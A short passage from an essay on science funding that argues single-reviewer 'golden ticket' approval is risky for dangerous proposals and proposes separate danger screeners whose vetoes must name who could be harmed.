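Approval by a single reviewer is particularly risky for dangerous proposals. Suppose ten reviewers each hold a golden ticket, which lets them approve a proposal alone, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous proposal for a safe one and backing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. The rule is designed to let the most enthusiastic reviewer decide, and with a dangerous proposal that is likely to be someone who underestimated the risk.

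People other than the scientific reviewers should therefore screen proposals for danger before anyone uses a ticket or draws a lottery, and they should be able to reject them. But a veto also lets screeners reject a proposal because of stigma, as the ethics committees that Ceci tested did. The screeners should have to tell the funder, in confidence, who could be harmed and how. Embarrassment to the funder or the field should not count as a danger.
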